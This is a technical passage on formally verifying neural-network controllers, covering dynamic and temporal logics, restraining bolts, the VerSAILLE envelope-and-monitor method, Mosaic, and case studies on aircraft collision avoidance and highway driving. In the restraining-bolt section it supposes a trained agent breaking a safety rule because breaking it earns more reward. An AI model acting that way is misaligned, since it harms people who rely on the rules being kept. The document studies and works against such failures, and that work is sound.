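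The condition h = h₀ is necessary because a network may be safe when its memory starts at the usual value h₀ but dangerous when it starts at another. If the memory carries over between trips, the formula has to allow every value it may have at the start of a trip.

Stating the claim is easy, but a proof also has to relate the memory to the world. The parcel robot from the first section has to remember whether it has delivered its parcel. In a handwritten controller, the invariant could be "if *delivered* is 1, the parcel is at its destination". For a recurrent network, somebody would have to work out which regions of possible memory values correspond to "delivered". Teuber and colleagues developed their method for feed-forward networks, which have no memory.

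Modelling an imperfect sensor takes two more steps. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, the program is `o := ∗ ; ?(|o − x| ≤ 0.25) ; a := g(o)`. It gives o an arbitrary value, discards values more than 0.25 metres from the true position x, and then runs the network g on o. Some value of o always passes the test, so the program cannot get stuck there.

### Rules about the order of events

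Many rules for agents are about the order of events, such as "after an alarm, report before moving", but the formulas so far describe only the state at the end of a run. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) introduced LDLf, a logic for such rules that keeps the notation of PDL but describes a single finite trace. A trace is a list of moments, with certain letters true at each. Inside LDLf's brackets, a condition such as *alarm* acts as a step from a moment when it is true to the next moment. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ is true at the end of every stretch of the trace that starts now and matches ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ is true at the end of at least one such stretch.

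The rule about alarms becomes

[true∗ ; alarm ; (¬report)∗] ¬move

Here true∗ matches any number of initial moments, *alarm* matches a moment with an alarm, and (¬report)∗ matches any number of later moments without a report. The agent must not be moving at the end of any such stretch. The trace *alarm, wait, report, move* satisfies the formula, but *alarm, wait, move, report* does not.

An agent that never moves again satisfies the rule without reporting anything. The formula [true∗ ; alarm]⟨true∗⟩report requires a report as well, except when the alarm occurs at the last moment, because no later moment exists. De Giacomo and Vardi use this effect to express "this is the last moment" as [true]false, which is true exactly when no further step is possible.

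Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL) can also express the rule about alarms, but it cannot express that an agent runs a self-test at every second step and may or may not test at the steps in between. In LDLf this is [(true ; true)∗] test. An LTL formula saying that the agent tests now, and that every test is followed by another two steps later, is too strict, because an agent that ran one extra test at step 3 would also have to test at steps 5, 7 and so on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that LDLf can express exactly the properties that finite automata can recognise, and that LTL on finite traces can express only some of them. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is still PSPACE-complete for both logics, which means that it takes at most polynomial memory and is as hard as any problem with that bound.

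Finite traces suit tasks that end. On a finite trace, "φ will always be true again later" only means that φ is true at the last moment. For an agent that runs indefinitely, we can require that every finite beginning of its run satisfy the formula. This works for prohibitions, such as the rule about moving. It doesn't work for the demand for a report, because if the report comes even one moment after the alarm, the beginning that ends at the alarm violates the formula.

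### From a formula to an automaton

De Giacomo and Vardi translate each formula into an automaton whose states are formulas. After each moment of the trace, the automaton moves to the formulas that must hold from the next moment on. For example, [ρ∗]φ requires φ now and [ρ∗]φ after every execution of ρ. The number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, but the automaton may have to track several requirements at once. An equivalent deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, can have a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances*, constructing the deterministic automaton takes exponentially less computation for versions of these logics that refer only to the past.

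Small rules usually give small automata. If at most one event happens at each moment, the rule about moving after an alarm needs three states:

| State | after *alarm* | after *report* | after *move* | after no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | report due | calm | calm | calm |
| report due | report due | calm | broken | report due |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The automaton also brings the rule back into ordinary dynamic logic. Let q be its state and δ the function in the table. Then

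start ∧ q = calm → [(a := g(x) ; environment ; q := δ(q, event))∗] q ≠ broken

means that the agent never breaks the rule. A requirement about the order of events has become a safety claim about a loop, at the price of one more variable.

### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) used such automata to train agents. A restraining bolt, named after the Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do, is a set of LTL or LDLf formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when its trace satisfies the formula. The bolt has its own sensors, and the features it uses to describe the world can be completely different from the agent's. From the bolt, the agent receives only the rewards and the current state of each automaton.

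The agent needs the automaton's state because the right action may depend on what has already happened. In the example above, moving is fine in the state "calm" but not in the state "report due", although the agent's own sensors may give the same readings in both. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that adding these states to the agent's inputs reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning.

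In one experiment, a simulated robot served two guests at a party. The bolt required it to bring everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot could not recognise people or remember whom it had served, but the bolt had access to each guest's identity, age and items received. After about a minute of simulation, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly. In another experiment, two agents played the video game Breakout under the same bolt, which required them to clear the bricks from left to right. Both learned to do this, although one could only move its paddle and the other could also shoot.

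The experiments show that such training can work, but not how reliably, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each task's time limit so that training always found a policy that complied with the rules. They state that their method does not guarantee compliance, even after training.

Even a perfectly trained agent may break the rules, because it maximises the total reward. Suppose a delivery earns 10 and obeying the rule about alarms earns 5. If stopping to report an alarm would make the delivery too late, the agent gets 10 for breaking the rule and 5 for obeying it, so the best policy breaks it. A larger reward for obedience would fix this case, but a policy that complies 99.9% of the time still collects nearly all of that reward. The rule may also be impossible to obey with the agent's available actions, since De Giacomo and colleagues do not restrict what a bolt may require.

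Proving compliance would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, but training doesn't require one because the world or a simulator produces both sets of features.

### Pixels, text and predicates

A similar difficulty arises whenever the words in a specification differ from the network's inputs. "Obstacle ahead" describes the world, but a driving network may take a few million pixel values as input, none of which means "obstacle". Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues study this problem in *Vehicle* for programs that contain networks. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer specify a network in units such as metres, although the network takes scaled numbers without units. An embedding function e converts the measurements into inputs for the network f, and another function u converts the output back. The g in the formulas above therefore stands for all three steps,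 u(f(e(x))).

They split a proof about such a program into three parts:

- The whole program is safe with any controller that has a certain property, stated in ordinary units.
- Any network that has a matching property, stated in scaled numbers, gives such a controller.
- The trained network has that matching property.

Interactive theorem provers work well for the first part and specialised network verifiers work well for the last, but neither is suited to the part in between. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

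Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading *cur* and the previous reading *prev*, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

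−1.25 < g(cur, prev) + 2·cur − prev < 1.25

The expression 2·cur − prev is where the car would be next if it kept drifting at the same rate, and g is the correction. Sensor errors can shift this estimate by up to 0.75 metres, and the wind can add another metre. Since 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, the car stays within half the width of the road.

The network takes the two readings as inputs, rescaled from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1. If s and t are the scaled readings and y is the output, the condition becomes 2.75 < 16s − 8t + y < 5.25 for all s and t between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few engineers would recognise that this condition is about a road. Vehicle derives it automatically and passes it to a verifier, which searches for values that violate it. Vehicle can also turn the specification into a training objective, but Daggitt and colleagues note that training this way does not guarantee compliance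 either.

In this example, the embedding is one line of arithmetic. For a camera, the embedding would have to give the exact image for every arrangement of cars, people and light, which a simulator only approximates. Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, either. Daggitt and colleagues concede that their method is not easy to apply to vision and language, where clear criteria for correctness are hard to find.

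An engineer can avoid part of the problem by using one network to estimate the distance to an obstacle and another to choose the action. A formula about the second network can then include the assumption that the estimate is off by at most some amount, such as the 0.25 metres above. This assumption needs separate evidence, and Daggitt and colleagues point to work that provides statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. A single network that goes from pixels to steering has no intermediate distance estimate, so a formula about it cannot include such an assumption.

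For an agent built on a language model, predicates apply most naturally to its actions. Such agents often act by calling software functions, so *report* and *move* can each stand for a log entry, and an LDLf formula about the log is precise. But a log entry only shows that the agent sent a report, and the report might not mention the alarm. A condition such as "the user has agreed" is harder to express as a predicate, because the agreement is somewhere in the text of the conversation.

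## Proving a neural controller safe for unlimited time

A dL proof that includes the whole network is usually infeasible, while network verifiers can handle the weights but not motion or time. Teuber and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a method called VerSAILLE ("Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes"). A person first proves in dL that a family of controllers is safe, without mentioning the network. A computer then checks that the network only takes actions that this family allows.

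*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) includes a simple car example that is enough to show every step. The car is at position p on a straight line and must keep p > 0, as if there were a wall at 0. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the velocity takes effect immediately.

### Hybrid programs

The programs of dL are called hybrid programs because they mix sudden changes, such as a new command, with continuous motion. They use the sequence, choice, test and repetition of PDL, but their basic steps are no longer bare labels:

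| Program | Meaning | Law for the box |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e | [x := e]φ(x) ↔ φ(e) |
| x := ∗ | set x to any real number | [x := ∗]φ ↔ φ is true for every x |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | let x follow the equation for any length of time while Q stays true | φ must be true at every moment that the motion can reach without leaving Q |

The car's motion between two decisions is the program *drive*:

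t := 0 ; (p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)

As in the cruise-control formula, the clock t limits the motion to at most T seconds.

Here we can solve the equation, since the position after t seconds is p + t·v. Many equations have no such formula, but dL also has rules for proving properties directly from the equation. For example, if x′ = x⁴ + 1 and x starts at or above zero, x can never become negative, because its rate of change is always positive.

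### A family of safe controllers

A control envelope is a program with free choices that describes every action we intend to allow. For the car, it is the program *choose*:

v := ∗ ; ?(p + T·v > 0)

The envelope allows any velocity at which the car would still be in front of the wall after T seconds. It can use a test to check this because it only defines what is allowed and will never drive the car. A test after a network's output is a problem, as discussed in the previous section, because the proof then skips the outputs that fail it.

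The claim about the envelope is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(choose ; drive)∗] p > 0

and p > 0 is itself a loop invariant:

1. By the induction rule, it is enough to show that one pass of *choose ; drive* preserves p > 0.
2. The laws for arbitrary assignment and for tests turn *choose* into a condition on v. The claim has to be true for every v with p + T·v > 0.
3. Solving the equation turns *drive* into a condition on t. If p > 0 and p + T·v > 0, then p + t·v > 0 has to be true for every t from 0 to T.
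4. It is true, because p + t·v lies between p and p + T·v, and both are positive.

After line 3, no programs are left, and the remaining statement is about real numbers with addition and multiplication. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true. The theorem prover KeYmaera X carries out such proofs and checks each step.

The cruise-control envelope of Teuber and colleagues has more cases. As before, p is the gap to the car ahead, v is the rate at which the gap changes, and B is the maximum braking. The controller may always brake as hard as possible. It may keep v constant if 2B(p + T·v) > v², and it may choose another acceleration if a longer condition of the same kind is true. The invariant is p > 0 ∧ 2B·p ≥ v², since a car that closes the gap at speed |v| uses up v²/(2B) of it while braking. Suppose B = 100 and T = 0.1, as in their experiments,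 and the gap shrinks at a speed of 20. Braking needs a gap of 2, and the car uses up another 2 if it waits until the next decision to brake. The controller may therefore keep v constant only if the gap is larger than 4.

Engineers need to find the envelope and its invariant only once for each physical system. They can prove an envelope in KeYmaera X, generate one with a synthesis tool, or take one from the control literature. A wide envelope is best, because one that allowed only full braking would be easy to prove safe, but no useful network would fit it.

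### From the envelope to a monitor

To compare a network with the envelope, we need a formula that is true of an action only if the envelope allows it. This is the controller monitor. It relates the values before the controller acts to the values afterwards, which carry a plus sign. For the car it is

p + T·v⁺ > 0

A procedure called ModelPlex derives the monitor automatically from the formula ⟨choose⟩ v = v⁺. The formula contains a diamond because the envelope allows many velocities, and we only need to know that v⁺ is one of them. By the laws of dL, the formula means that some v satisfies p + T·v > 0 and v = v⁺, which simplifies to the monitor above. The full monitor also contains p⁺ = p, so a controller cannot pass by overwriting the recorded position.

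VerSAILLE uses the monitor formula before deployment to check all the network's possible actions at once, whereas a shield can evaluate the formula each time the network acts.

### The mirror and the soundness theorem

Teuber and colleagues ask whether the system keeps its safety guarantee if the network replaces the envelope. The network enters the proof through its mirror, the dL program from the previous section that computes exactly g:

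v⁺ := ∗ ; ?(v⁺ = g(p)) ; v := v⁺

The mirror picks an arbitrary number, discards it unless it equals the network's output, and stores it in v. It cannot get stuck, because a network has an output for every input. The arithmetic of dL has no ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the condition v⁺ = g(p) stands for a longer formula. For each hidden unit with input z and output r, this formula contains

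(z ≥ 0 ∧ r = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ r = 0)

Nobody has to work through this long program in KeYmaera X, because the soundness theorem proves the safety claim without opening the mirror up. Let J be the invariant of the envelope's loop and M the monitor. The theorem is as follows:

> If no input satisfies J while the network's output violates M, then start → [(mirror ; environment)∗] safe is valid.

The proof is an induction over the passes of the loop. J is true at the start. If J is true before a pass, the network's action satisfies M, so the envelope could have taken the same action and its loop could have made the same pass. We already know that every pass of the envelope's loop preserves J, and that J implies safety.

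The network's loop refines the envelope's loop because the envelope's loop can do everything the network's loop can do from a permitted start. The network may do anything in states outside J, such as those after a crash, because its loop never reaches them.

Refinement transfers box formulas but not diamond formulas, so reaching a goal needs a separate proof. For example, a network that always outputs v = 0 passes the car's check and never hits the wall, but it can't take the car from 10 to 100, as the envelope could.

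A network can also fail the check and still be safe. Suppose an engineer proves an envelope that keeps the car more than 1 unit from the wall, with invariant p > 1 and monitor p + T·v⁺ > 1. If T = 1, a network that halves the distance to the wall in every pass never hits the wall, but it violates this monitor at p = 1.5 because it moves the car to 0.75. A failed check shows that the network has left the envelope, and someone then has to find out whether the envelope was too strict.

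Engineers usually train a network for a limited range of inputs. Teuber and colleagues let the check cover only that range by adding a test to the environment that discards every run that leaves it. This weakens the guarantee. If the check covers positions up to 100 and the network drives the car to 101, the theorem no longer applies, even though the car is far from the wall. An easy remedy for this car is to feed every position above 100 to the network as 100, because a velocity that is safe at 100 is also safe further from the wall.

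### Two networks for the car

Let T = 1 and consider a network with two hidden units:

g(p) = −0.5·ReLU(p) − 0.2·ReLU(1 − p)

Suppose the car starts at p = 10 and each pass lasts the full second. While p is at least 1, the second unit outputs zero and the distance halves on each pass. The positions after the first five passes are 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.2375. The sixth pass takes the car to about −0.034, which is past the wall. A car that starts at 1,000 crashes on the thirteenth pass, so starting farther away only delays the crash.

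The check does not simulate any of this. It looks for an input with p > 0 and p + g(p) ≤ 0, and the two units leave only two cases:

- If p ≥ 1, then p + g(p) = 0.5p, which is positive.
- If 0 < p < 1, then p + g(p) = 0.7p − 0.2, which is zero or negative when p ≤ 2/7.

The unsafe region is therefore everything from 0 up to 2/7, or about 0.286. The car's fifth position, 0.2375, lies inside it.

Without the second unit, the network is g(p) = −0.5·ReLU(p), and p + g(p) = 0.5p for every positive p, so no input violates the monitor. If the arithmetic is exact, the soundness theorem implies that the car never reaches the wall, however many passes it makes. If T were 2, so that the controller could wait 2 seconds between decisions, the same network would fail, because p + 2·(−0.5p) = 0.

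Many policies output a score for each action instead of a number such as v. Prebet and colleagues study a highway car whose network scores braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. They write a second envelope that gives the three scores arbitrary values, derives the acceleration from the highest score and then applies the safety conditions. Using a KeYmaera X formula of the form α ≤ β ("α refines β"), they prove that the new loop moves the car only in ways the original loop allows. The resulting monitor is a condition on the scores, so a verifier can check the network against it directly. They also had to remove from this condition quantities that the network does not receive, such as the clock, and proved that the shorter condition is equivalent as long as the surrounding software works as specified.

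### Queries that ordinary verifiers cannot take

Prebet and colleagues point out that the check for the simple car has a form that most network verifiers accept. These tools take a network f and decide whether every input with property P gives an output with property Q. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives this as the standard form of the problem. Tools such as Marabou and nnenum also require every condition to be a linear inequality. With a fixed pattern of active units, a ReLU network is a linear function, so it maps a region with flat sides to another such region, and testing whether two of these regions overlap is routine. The query must also consist of one list of input conditions that must all be true, followed by a list of alternative unsafe outputs.

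The cruise-control query meets neither requirement. Its invariant contains v², its monitor multiplies the acceleration by the gap, and the query freely nests "and" and "or" across conditions on inputs and outputs. The obstacle is mainly in the solvers, since the formal grammar for the common query language in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) already permits multiplication and nested "and" and "or".

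Sometimes a careful choice of property avoids the problem. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verify a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. In their model, the concentration from one dose rises and falls along a curve made of exponentials, but the height of its peak is proportional to the dose. The condition on the network is therefore

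c + k·dose ≤ limit

where c is the current concentration and k is a constant for each patient. This is linear and plays the same role as p + T·v > 0. Sirman and colleagues use the proof assistant Rocq to show that the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has peaked before the next one. Marabou then checks the network.

The network also takes the patient's temperature and white blood cell count as inputs. Sirman and colleagues hold these at their initial values in the argument because the limit concerns only the concentration. But the dose depends on both inputs, so the network check has to cover every value they may take during treatment.

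### How Mosaic splits a query

For queries that stay nonlinear, Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, a procedure that reduces one complicated query to many simple ones that an existing verifier can answer.

It starts by putting linear approximations next to each curved condition. Take p ≥ v²/200, the cruise-control condition for B = 100, with v between 0 and 100. A coarse approximation splits the range at v = 50:

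| | v ≤ 50 | v > 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter condition | p ≥ 12.5 | p ≥ 50 |
| Looser condition | p ≥ 0 | p ≥ 12.5 |

The stricter condition implies the curved one, which in turn implies the looser one. At v = 60, the exact boundary is p = 18, but the approximations determine whether the curved condition holds only when p is below 12.5 or at least 50. Mosaic also keeps the curved condition in the query for later use.

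The next step divides the input space into tiles that do not overlap. A solver for propositional logic treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and searches for combinations that make the query true. An arithmetic solver discards impossible combinations, such as v > 50 together with v < 40. Each remaining combination of linear input conditions defines one tile. For every tile, Mosaic collects all unsafe outputs into one list, which gives a linear query in the standard layout.

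Grouping by tile saves work because verifiers like nnenum run mostly on computing which outputs the network can produce from a region. If three input regions have seven unsafe output regions between them, handling each unsafe region separately takes seven of these computations, while Mosaic needs three. For one query about aircraft collision avoidance, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries. For the cruise-control query, Mosaic produced 20 queries instead of up to 2,400 combinations.

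If the verifier finds no counterexample in any tile, the network passes. But a counterexample may be false, because the linear query allows states that the original query excludes. For example, the state v = 60, p = 15 satisfies the looser condition above but lies outside the invariant, so an unsafe action there is not a real counterexample.

Mosaic recovers exactness by looking at the region around each counterexample in which the same hidden units stay active. Inside this region, the whole network is a single linear function. Mosaic substitutes that function into the original curved conditions and uses a solver for nonlinear arithmetic to check whether they have a solution in the region. For cruise control, this problem has only two unknowns, p and v, regardless of the network's size. If there is a solution, the network violates the monitor. If not, Mosaic discards the region and continues.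 It can also go through all such regions to map every input at which the network leaves the envelope, and engineers can use this map for retraining.

Teuber and colleagues prove that, for networks made of linear pieces and inputs in a bounded range, Mosaic reports a violation exactly when there is one.

### Decidability and cost

How much of the method applies depends on the activation functions, the fixed operations that the network's units carry out:

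| Activation functions | Example | Soundness theorem applies | Check is decidable | Mosaic applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes | yes | yes, in their tool |
| Other piecewise linear | leaky ReLU | yes | yes | yes, in theory |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | yes | yes | no |
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, tanh | yes | not established | no |

Noetherian functions are smooth functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves. The sigmoid σ is one, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Softmax is another, but a policy that picks the highest score can often omit it, since softmax preserves the order of the scores.

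The check is decidable for a given invariant and monitor that are both written in polynomial arithmetic. This follows from Tarski's result, because a network made of polynomial pieces can be written in that arithmetic too. No algorithm can decide every dL formula, so finding an envelope and proving it safe may still take human ingenuity.

The check can take a long time even when it is decidable. For a network with N ReLU units and I inputs, and a query with M inequalities, Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time of order 2 to the power of M + N + 2ᴵ. Encoding the whole network in real arithmetic would raise this to 2 to the power of M + 2ᴺ⁺ᴵ. With 128 units and two inputs, the exponents are M + 132 and M + 2¹³⁰. Even the smaller worst case is impractical, but many units stay active or inactive throughout a tile, so the number of activation patterns is usually far smaller. Some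 exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even for linear queries.

Teuber and colleagues also tried the direct encoding on their larger cruise-control network, before and after retraining. Of six general-purpose solvers, one ran out of memory, three had not finished after 12 hours, and two stopped without an answer. Their tool, which combines Mosaic with nnenum, took 87 seconds to find violations in the original network and 124 seconds to verify the retrained one.

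### Other ways to verify a neural controller

Open-loop verifiers analyze only the network. VerSAILLE uses one, but an open-loop result doesn't establish safety by itself, as with the claim about braking in the previous section. The envelope's proof supplies a property strong enough to establish safety if the verifier shows that the network satisfies it.

Closed-loop tools analyse the network and the physics together. They start with a set of states and compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed time. Each step may add states that the system cannot reach. For example, with the safe network g(p) = −0.5·ReLU(p), a car starting between 1 and 2 has a velocity between −1 and −0.5. If a tool adds the two ranges, it places the car between 0 and 1.5 after one step, although the true range is 0.5 to 1. After two steps it gives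 a range of −0.75 to 1.5, so it can no longer rule out a crash. Real tools track the link between position and velocity and are much more accurate, but their errors also accumulate.

This approach needs no invariant and suits tasks that end, such as parking. Research on it is still active. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying nonlinear systems with neural controllers, includes a fixed number of time steps in its definition of such a system. For a controller like the two-unit network above, whatever number is chosen, some starting point needs more steps.

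A closed-loop tool could in principle prove safety for unlimited time by showing that a single step from any state in the invariant leads back into it. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, a leading tool. NNV needs regions with flat sides, but the cruise-control invariant has a curved boundary, so they had to approximate it. Enlarging the region brought in states from which a crash was unavoidable, while shrinking it left out the states near the boundary, where a wrong action is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV verified a network as safe on the shrunken region even though they already had concrete examples of that network crashing.

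They also compared running times on cruise control. NNV took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second, and three other closed-loop tools reached no conclusion. Their tool took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time over the whole range, apart from gaps below 0.08. The comparison leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope, which closed-loop tools don't require.

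The two approaches can also work together. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets to build the envelope. It looks for a set of states that the system never leaves as long as every control input comes from the envelope. A computation over a finite time horizon is enough to establish this, and a dL proof then extends the guarantee to all later times.

Barrier certificates can also prove a controller safe for unlimited time. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive at the start, zero or negative in every unsafe state, and unable to fall to zero while the system runs. For the simple car with a safe controller, p is a barrier certificate. The condition "the function is positive" is an invariant, so the logic is the same as before. However, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, so they do not need to know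 a safe envelope in advance.

A learned certificate may be wrong, so it needs its own proof. In continuous time, that proof again involves nonlinear queries about networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work on continuous-time controllers had verified only linear controllers with a single layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses scale, and Mosaic might also help, since it accepts nonlinear queries. If a safe envelope is already known, using it avoids the need to prove a learned certificate, and the same proof can be reused after each retraining. Without a known envelope, a learned certificate may be the only practical option.

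### Systems written in several languages

Besides the neural network, a deployed controller contains ordinary software that reads the sensors, scales the numbers and turns the network's highest score into a command. This software's arithmetic differs from the real arithmetic of dL. Suppose a Java program stores a speed of 50 metres per second as 50,000 millimetres per second and squares it to find the braking distance. The result, 2.5 billion, is too large for a standard Java integer and wraps around to about −1.8 billion. The computed braking distance would then be negative, so the program would treat the available room as sufficient. A dL model of the same rule would not contain this error.

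There is a dynamic logic for Java, with its own prover, KeY, but it cannot describe motion. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, combine such logics so that one program can contain parts in different languages. Their example is a car that approaches a stop sign, and its loop has the form

(Java controller ; pass the values on ; motion in dL)∗

Nesting a box from one logic inside a box from the other, as in [Java controller][motion] safe, describes only one run of the controller followed by one period of motion. To repeat them in a loop, both must be in the same program. The combined logic allows this and also lets engineers reuse existing proofs from KeY and KeYmaera X.

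To join the framework, a logic must provide its variables, basic formulas and programs, and meet a few conditions on how they behave. The framework then adds sequence, choice, tests and repetition across languages, together with proof rules for them. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Isabelle that all these rules are sound. They also proved relative completeness, meaning that under the usual assumptions, proving something about the combined system is no harder in principle than reasoning about its parts and the data they share.

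The controller in their example is handwritten Java code, so the work does not itself verify a neural policy. Prebet and colleagues' result for a car assumes that the software around the network correctly turns scores into accelerations. A combined logic could include that software in the loop and replace the assumption with a proof.

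## What the proofs have shown, and where they stop

In the published case studies that use VerSAILLE, more networks have failed the check than passed it. Two of the networks that failed are highway controllers that had not crashed in 1,000 simulated drives.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft is on a collision course. Its vertical part issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the advisory, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 45 units. The networks are meant to prevent near collisions without alerting the pilot too often. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100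 feet vertically.

Teuber and colleagues checked eight of these networks against an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe in dL. The check covered an intruder in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, and the period from 40 to 6 seconds before the aircraft would meet. It left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Total time (hours) | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
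|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 | 0.04 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 | 1.39 |
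| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises the pilot to descend at that rate instead, and six seconds later there is a near collision that a different advisory would have avoided.

The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because a network that divides its input space into more linear pieces can have more regions without being unsafe more often. Besides retraining the network, engineers can use the list of regions to decide where a backup controller should take over.

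The "do not climb" network passed only because Mosaic is exact. With linear approximations alone, the verifier reported false counterexamples for it.

The two successful proofs don't establish that the whole system is safe, because a different network takes over as soon as the advisory changes. They also assume that the intruder flies level. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

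Closed-loop tools can check such networks much faster, but under narrower conditions. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) describes a yearly friendly competition in which five of these tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark uses smaller collision-avoidance networks, with 5 hidden layers of 20 units, and tests whether the aircraft avoids a near collision for ten seconds. There are four possible initial vertical speeds, and the initial height difference is between 129 and 133 feet. The proofs in the table cover a range of heights 4,000 times as wide. The tool CORA needed less than 0.2 seconds for each speed. Assuming that the pilot always picks the worst acceleration the advisory permits, it verified one of the four cases and found violations in the other three.

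### Cruise control and an airship

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues' tool took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples, depending on the network's size and the approximation used. The result holds for unlimited time, but only for a model in which the car ahead drives at constant speed and the following car responds to commands immediately.

The competition's cruise-control benchmark has more realistic physics, with air drag and a delay between the command and the acceleration, and the car ahead slows down. CORA took about 3 seconds to verify that the following car keeps a safe distance, but only for 5 seconds of driving and from a small set of starting states. Neither result implies the other.

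Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of failure easy to miss. Suppose a crash requires strong wind from one side for ten steps in a row, and training draws the wind independently at each step with a 10% chance of such a gust. Any given ten steps have a one in ten billion chance of producing the crash, so training would almost certainly never include it. In real wind, however, a gust from the left often follows another gust from the left. The box formula requires safety in every wind, however unlikely.

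### Two networks for a highway

The 2025 highway study by Prebet and colleagues compares a dL proof with a simulator in more detail. The organisers of a case-study challenge had supplied a written specification and a driving simulator, highway-env.

Prebet and colleagues first proved an envelope safe for two cars in one lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any time, within its physical limits. The controlled car has to react at least every T seconds, and its brakes may deliver less than their maximum power but never less than a guaranteed minimum. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the proof for a car driving behind the other, and about 16 for a car driving ahead.

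At the start, the car behind must be able to avoid a crash if both cars brake. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the car ahead can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the car behind can rely on only 3. The car ahead needs 90 metres to stop and the car behind needs 150, so the gap between them must be more than 60 metres.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a network with two layers of 256 units. It had no crashes in 1,000 drives in the standard simulator, but the verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. They started simulations from the representative inputs that the verifier returned for these regions. The simulations produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the network could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

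In another test, they chose 1,000 starting states from which a crash was avoidable, made the car ahead brake hard, and gave the network's car only its guaranteed minimum braking. The network's car crashed 996 times.

The next network had two layers of only 16 units, which made it easier to verify. Prebet and colleagues also changed the training so that safe control was possible from 80% of the starting states, and a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also assumed that the brakes always deliver full power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car.

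It still failed verification. The check covered two to five cars, assuming each additional car was faster than the one behind it, and found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

These results are compatible with the 1,000 drives without a crash. By the usual statistical rule, no crashes in 1,000 independent drives means the crash rate is probably below about 0.3%. This bound applies only when starting states are chosen the same way as in the test drives. The verifier searches for the worst starting states, including those that would rarely occur in the simulator.

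### When the simulator departs from the specification

Prebet and colleagues traced many of the failures to differences between the written specification and highway-env:

| | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | slows a moving car | lowers a target speed, which may still be above the current speed |
| Braking power | may vary between a minimum and a maximum | always the maximum |
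| Other cars | may brake as hard as they can at any time | hardly ever brake hard |
| Starting states | any state that satisfies the starting condition | apparently a small part of these |
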